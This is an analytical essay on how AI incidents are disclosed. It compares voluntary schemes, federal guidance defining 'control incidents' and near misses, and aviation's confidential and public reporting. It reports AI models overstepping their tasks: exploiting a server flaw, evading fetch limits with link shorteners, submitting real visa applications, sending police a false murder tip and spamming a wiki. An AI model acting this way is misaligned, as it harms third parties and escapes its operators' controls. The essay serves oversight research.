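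If the scheme had existed in June 2026, it would have covered the wiki activity, which is an improvement on treating it as a matter for research papers. But because the activity involved a third party's website and took some work to understand, OpenAI could have put it on the slowest track, which has no fixed time limit, and Reuters might still have reported it first.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. The voluntary scheme apparently did not clear the backlog, since California's complaint in November alleged that OpenAI had left more than 50 incidents unpublished. Outsiders cannot check that figure because OpenAI does not publish how many cases it has flagged but left out.

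### Anthropic's October disclosures

As far as is known, no newsroom had found any of the information in Anthropic's next batch of disclosures before the company published it. In July, before the wiki story, the company had begun reviewing records of its models' tests. It looked first at hacking tests and then at a much wider range of tasks in which Claude could have reached the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered these much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier. Search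 Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a script that would return any file on the server, read the script's code, and used a flaw in it to finish the calculation.

Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, some of which were government agencies. It said they had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency. Two of the agencies then provided the information Anthropic had omitted.

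#### The visa applications

A State Department official confirmed that a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through a live government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but switched to the real one when the practice form did not work. The department processed none of the applications.

Sources disagree about when the applications were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. If PJ Media's dates are right, most of the forms sat in a government system for about 14 months before Anthropic told anyone, rather than a few months at most. The Times is a stronger source than PJ Media, which is an opinion site. But PJ Media's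 dates fit better with UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios by way of Anadolu Agency and lists the August applications before the one in May.

#### The false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a message that appeared to come from a witness. The message claimed that the sender had seen someone matching "the description", although the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the message. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department involved and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

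By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, nine more to tell the police, and another two to tell the public. The disclosure delay was the last 11 days, which would meet California's 15-day limit if the law applied. The police complained mostly about the first 72 days. A reporting deadline does not limit that period, because it runs only from when the company finds something, and this could give a company a small reason to search less thoroughly.

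### The federal government asks for reports

President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, five days before Anthropic published. "Super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

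On 9 October an FTC spokesman wrote on X that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional" (Geo News, *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The statement did not specify what counts as an incident, how the government would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that stayed silent. Congress had passed no law requiring such disclosure, so the demand was better described as strong political pressure than as a legal duty.

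The force has since started work on a procedure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that the force used its first formal meeting to ask Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering mandatory reporting. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, wants officials to be able to verify companies' claims rather than just "sit around and wait" for them, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The force's recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, at the start of February 2027.

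#### Control incidents and near misses

Three federal agencies published more precise guidance on 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from the national standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. It also defines two terms:

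- In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set to limit the task or to ensure human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit.
- A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent misbehaves because someone planted hostile instructions on a web page, the agent is therefore not the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

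An incident can qualify without hurting anyone or affecting anyone outside the company. The German wiki incident would almost certainly qualify, because agents that were only supposed to read websites wrote to the wiki thousands of times. The police tip probably would too. The model's instructions did not forbid it to submit forms, but "implicit" policies surely include not inventing evidence in a murder case. The Gemini intrusions are harder to classify. Google's model had instructions to hack a target and mistook real companies for it, but the guidance expressly mentions exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. In all three cases, the word "significant" leaves the developer considerable discretion.

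The last three reporting practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any existing legal duties, voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and publish details "where appropriate" as early as feasible. Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

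Even if every company followed the guidance, reporters would still have much to uncover, because each company decides when publication is appropriate. The guidance's definitions do help reporters, who can now ask a company how many control incidents it has had this year. A company that refuses to answer will find it harder to use the excuse that the industry has no agreed terms.

### The argument for shielding reports from publicity

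The case for keeping incident reports away from journalists depends on three premises: learning from incidents requires candid reports, publicity brings blame and lawsuits, and people who fear blame and lawsuits are less candid. If all three hold, publicity reduces learning, and more incidents happen.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for collective learning, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. Wei and Heim explain that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because a voluntary system meant for learning fails if those reporting incidents expect fines, while a system meant to hold companies accountable needs the power to impose them.

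Aviation is the usual model because it has both a confidential reporting system and a very public one. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, which runs the system, removes names and other identifying details from the reports and adds some of them to a public database. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, holds public hearings and names the airline and manufacturer in its published findings.

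#### Whether learning needs candour

The history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) supports this premise. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier for the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976.

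A pilot who misheard an instruction in 1974 might have been the only person who could report it. AI developers have much better records of what their systems did. Anthropic found the false police tip by searching transcripts, without anyone having to admit to anything. Candour still affects whether anybody searches, and it matters for learning what the transcripts leave out, such as why nobody had set up an alert or whether an engineer had raised the problem and given up.

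#### Whether publicity brings blame and lawsuits

Reporting incidents candidly can expose AI companies to legal risk and extra scrutiny. Hoefer notes that a report that explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't. Members of Congress, for example, questioned Anthropic about the intrusions it announced in July. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar then repeated a question the company had not answered, about whether anybody had noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July.

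In aviation, anyone can read a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, but a federal statute bars its use in suits for damages, although lawyers can use the investigators' factual findings. Families still sue airlines after crashes, but they have to prove their case with evidence other than the report. The NTSB can therefore publish its view of the cause without deciding the lawsuit. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI incident reports. This would address much of the fear of lawsuits while keeping the reports public, but it wouldn't protect companies from bad press.

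#### Whether fear makes people less candid

Some evidence supports this, although none of it isolates the effect of publicity. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to guarantee air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to about 980 in the first year after it, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. The law introduced both guarantees at once, and protection from punishment may explain most of the increase.

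In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed executives at 203 American hospitals. 69% of the executives thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own internal system, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These were predictions, and the executives had a stake in the answer. Executives in states that already had mandatory public systems were more willing than those in other states to let the state name their hospital, though most still opposed it. Some of the fear may therefore fade with experience.

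The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. An airline can't keep a crash private. It must notify the NTSB immediately, and the NTSB tells the public. A company reporting that its agent broke into somebody else's system is much like the airline, while an engineer who admits to leaving a test connected to the internet is more like the pilot. The comparison with aviation therefore supports protecting the engineer's account of a near miss, but gives little support for letting the company keep an intrusion secret.

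AI also lacks two of the institutions that make the arrangement work. Pilots could trust NASA's promise of confidentiality because NASA does not regulate them. NIST and the NSA might be able to make a similar promise, since neither can fine an AI developer for an unsafe model. But the chairman of an enforcement agency helps lead the same administration's task force, and Clayton has described the government as a "cop on the beat". A company's lawyers would want to know whether a near-miss report sent to NIST could reach the FTC.

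AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The closest is an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's summer intrusions. For an initial eight weeks, METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave its reviewers, but Anthropic chose the investigator and must agree to any extension. The NTSB does not need a company's consent, and it controls what companies tell the press during an investigation. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about an investigation after the company briefed reporters on it.

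### What only outsiders can expose

The main reply to the candour argument is that the reports in a confidential system don't show what is missing. If a developer files no reports, the regulator cannot tell whether nothing happened or something happened and the developer did not report it. Someone outside the system has to find an event that should have been reported, as Reuters and the researchers did for the wiki.

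Confidentiality can also protect people other than those who report. In 2007 the Associated Press asked NASA for the results of a survey of about 24,000 pilots, which reportedly showed that some kinds of close call were more common than the government's figures implied. NASA, which also collects pilots' confidential safety reports, could have released the results without naming any pilot. It refused, partly because they might damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. Neither concern was about whether pilots would report candidly. After the Associated Press reported the refusal, Congress held a hearing, and NASA released an edited version of the data on the last day of the year.

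Press disclosure is limited because reporters find few cases and, as the incident databases show, find them unevenly. A company deciding whether to stay silent therefore faces a risk that depends on how many incidents it leaves unreported and how closely reporters follow it. As a hypothetical example, suppose reporters have a 4% chance of discovering any one incident that a famous developer leaves unreported, and that each discovery is independent. If the developer has one unreported incident, reporters will probably not discover it. If it has 50, there is an 87% chance that they will find at least one, although they will find only about two on average. If the chance per incident is 0.5% for a developer that few reporters follow, the chance that they will find at least one of 50 is only 22%.

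The press can be a reasonable deterrent to habitual silence at OpenAI or Google, but it does little to deter a single serious omission, or any omission at an obscure company. It also cannot tell officials about the 48 incidents it did not find. Press disclosure therefore works better as a check on official reporting than as a replacement for it.

Public discussion raises questions that neither a regulator nor a single newsroom could easily come up with. Arnold and Llerena, who favour confidentiality for companies' technical secrets, note that some of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack came from academics, sceptics online and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. These people could ask those questions only because the basic facts were public.

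### Designs that use both channels

A reporting system can protect some details and publish others. The table compares four designs, which a government could combine.

| Design | What the public would get | What reporters would still have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential detail with public summaries | An account of each incident, or totals | Names, causes, and anything the company never filed |
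| Published filing dates | Who reported, when, and how late | What happened, and anything the company never filed |
| Reports accepted from outsiders | Nothing directly | Whether officials followed up, and behaviour that only insiders can see |
| Reporting of near misses | Nothing, unless officials publish summaries | Which warnings officials received and ignored |

Summaries of incident reports need specific details to be useful. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the Dallas Morning News searched the ASRS's public database and found complaints about the aircraft that American pilots had filed months earlier. One captain had called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The reporters did not need the pilots' names, which NASA had removed. A yearly total, which is roughly what California plans to publish, would not have revealed these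 complaints. Anonymity is harder to preserve in AI because there are so few leading developers. An account of agents that took over a wiki, for example, would identify OpenAI almost as clearly as naming it. Officials could wait several months before publishing, or accept that the company will be identifiable and keep only its employees anonymous.

Publishing filing dates does little to make companies less candid, because the contents stay confidential. The United States already does something similar for automated driving. Since 2021 companies have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which publishes data on each one, including the company's name. Companies can ask it to withhold the description as confidential business information, as Tesla has done. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of its reports months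 after the crashes, when the rules allowed a few days at most. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. The agency had noticed the delays by comparing dates, and a similar public log in Brussels would let anyone do the same for the wiki. Companies might object, correctly, that an entry without details encourages speculation, but they could respond to the speculation by publishing more.

Accepting reports from outsiders helps when some of the evidence is outside the company. Wei and Heim cite research finding that products became safer when members of the public could report problems to regulators. They describe how American authorities receive reports about pesticides from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. The moderator of the German wiki could have filed a report in June if he had known that the spam on his site came from AI agents and that an office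 accepted such reports. But California does not have to review the reports it accepts from the public, and if nobody reads them, a person with good evidence would do better to contact a reporter.

The fourth design would probably change what regulators know the most. Hoefer notes that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has proposed extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Regulators would then hear about an agent's near escape before they heard about an actual one. They would also need enough staff to read the reports. The ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year and analyses only some of them in depth, and a developer running thousands of automated tests could generate near misses much faster than pilots do.

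The candour argument for confidentiality is also strongest for near misses, because an engineer can often keep one quiet and nobody has been hurt who would deserve an explanation. It would be sensible to keep individual accounts of near misses confidential, as aviation does, and to publish the date and nature of any incident that reached somebody outside the company. The confidential files would hold many of the facts that reporters now get from employees. After a serious incident, reporters would want to know how many similar warnings the government already had, and without a published log they would need a leak to find out.
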